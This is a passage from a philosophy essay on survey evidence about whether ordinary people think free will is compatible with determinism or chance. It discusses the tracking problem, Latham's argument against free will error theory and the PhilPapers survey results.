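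A compatibilist could object that the test was too strict, since anyone who put the chance of Jeremy acting differently at just 1 in 100 counted as making the mistake. Some participants may have doubted the computer instead of thinking that Jeremy's future was open. More than three-quarters of those who read about the supercomputer thought it was impossible, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about the repeating universe, and intrusion was less common among the second group. Participants may also have meant only that Jeremy would have acted differently if the past had been different. Nadelhoffer and colleagues reply that this is equally true of a robot, yet people gave robots a lower chance of acting differently.

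Their statistical analysis suggests that people judged humans to be freer than robots and therefore gave them a greater chance of acting differently. If this is right, the mistake is evidence about the concept of free will, because people would have little reason to add an open future to Jeremy's story unless they thought free will required one.

In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer use the term "tracking problem" for the difficulty of getting people to keep determinism in mind, which is still unsolved. In a May 2025 comment on The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), Murray wrote that the three of them had found that participants tend to give inconsistent answers about determinism. If bypassing explains many of the "no" answers and intrusion many of the "yes" answers, it is hard to say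 how many people on either side understood the question.

### What people think of undetermined choices

Most studies cover only determinism, but the dilemma also includes the claim that chance removes control. Carstensen tested both halves and found that people tend to think free will is incompatible with determinism but compatible with chance. This fits the answers about Universe B, where most people thought the rapist and the tax cheat could be fully responsible.

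Nichols and Knobe describe an earlier study in which Nichols asked children and adults whether an event had to happen if everything in the world was the same up until it happened. They were more likely to say that a pot of water had to boil than that a girl had to steal a candy bar.

So most people don't seem to share Hume's view that an undetermined act is outside the agent's control. But the description of Universe B may make this view too easy to reject. It says that the past does not completely cause Mary's decision and that she could have decided differently, but it doesn't prompt readers to ask what settles which decision she makes. Van Inwagen's replays were meant to prompt that question. In 2005, Nahmias and colleagues suggested a version of the replays for surveys, in which participants would read that a person makes one decision in half of the replays and another in the rest, and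 then say whether the person decides freely. If most people still said yes, we would have better evidence that chance doesn't worry them.

### Could we be wrong about which acts are free?

Latham (2019), in *The Conceptual Impossibility of Free Will Error Theory*, argues that free will exists whether or not determinism is true, because of what the words mean:

1. We call people's acts free when, for example, they think about what to do and then do what they want. We call acts unfree when they result from coercion, manipulation or mental illness.
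2. We need this distinction for many of our practices, and those practices are in good order.
3. "Free will" refers to whatever most of the acts we call free have in common and the others lack.
4. There is some such difference between them.
5. So we may be wrong about particular acts, but we could not be wrong about most of them.

Latham compares this to finding out that we live in a computer simulation. We would conclude that trees are made of something surprising, not that there are no trees.

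Roskies and Nichols found in 2008 that people were more willing to say that free will exists in a determined world if that world was our own than if it was merely possible. Latham suggests that our concept of free will is conditional, which would explain why the surveys conflict. On this view, if our world is undetermined, free will requires indeterminism in every possible world, but if our world is determined, the abilities that compatibilists describe are enough.

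Latham's own experiments give this idea only limited support. About 82 per cent of participants thought our world is undetermined. With the conditional concept, they should have said that we would still have free will if our world turned out to be determined, but on the whole they were unsure. People who thought our world is determined were also unsure in the case meant to test them. Latham attributes this to a conflict between what people believe and what they are trying to imagine. But people would also be unsure if they did not understand the question, or if their concept of free will did not settle the answer.

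Step 3 is doubtful even if people would go on calling themselves free. Judges at witch trials also sorted people into two groups, and the accused may well have had something in common, such as having many enemies. We don't conclude that witches existed and were simply people with many enemies. "Witch" meant someone with magical powers, so the judges were systematically wrong. Similarly, "free will" may mean more than whatever the acts we call free have in common.

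Latham could answer that witch trials were a bad practice and our practices concerning freedom are not. But Latham assumes the second claim and leaves the argument for it to another paper. Strawson would reject that assumption for any practice that treats people as ultimately responsible, and Pereboom thinks we should doubt whether anyone deserves blame.

Latham accepts the argument's surprising consequence that we would still have free will if aliens called Dromes controlled all our thoughts and acts. Balaguer draws the opposite conclusion about control by Martians. The students who judged the manipulated agent unfree might agree with Balaguer, although their story was about one unusual person and Latham's is about everyone.

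Some people seem to believe that characters in a story have free will no matter what the story describes. *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions* (2015) reports five studies in which people generally distinguished determinism from fatalism, but many still judged that a person fated to do something does it freely. This fits Latham's claim that no discovery would make us give up believing in free will. But if people would attribute free will in any story, their answers are poor evidence of what they think free will requires.

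Latham also describes a weaker version of the thesis, in which we have two concepts of free will. One concerns the underlying nature of our acts, and nothing may satisfy it. The other marks the everyday difference between, say, Alice lying because she fears a row and Alice lying because someone is holding a gun to her head. This version is easier to accept, but people who deny free will agree that this difference exists and dispute whether it is enough to make Alice deserve blame.

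### Philosophers, and the limits of a vote

Philosophers who know the arguments still disagree about free will. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, about 19 per cent favoured libertarianism and about 11 per cent thought that there is no free will. The share of compatibilists was almost the same as in 2009. These results do not show what "free will" ordinarily means, since years of argument may have changed how philosophers use the term.

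The surveys are good evidence that most ordinary people, at least in the United States, believe human decisions are undetermined. But people could believe this without thinking that free will requires it. The best evidence about what they think free will requires comes from participants who understood that the act in the story was determined, and they were divided. In the twenty-country survey, 47 per cent of these participants said that Bill acted freely. In the study by Nadelhoffer and colleagues, 39 per cent said the same of the human beings described.

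So the charge that compatibilists change the subject is probably true for only some people's use of "free will", and so is the charge of incoherence. Even if people think free will requires an open future, their concept is incoherent only if nobody could control an undetermined act, and surveys can't establish whether that is true.

Most people may think that Mary controls a decision that the past leaves open, and they may be wrong. Most people might also think a village could have a barber who lives there and shaves all the villagers who don't shave themselves, and no others. No such barber could exist, because he would have to shave himself if and only if he did not. If people think Mary has control because their own options feel open, their agreement adds little evidence that she does, since a mind that compares options might feel this way in any kind of world. If 90 per cent thought that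 Mary's decision was out of her control, that would be an equally weak argument against libertarians.
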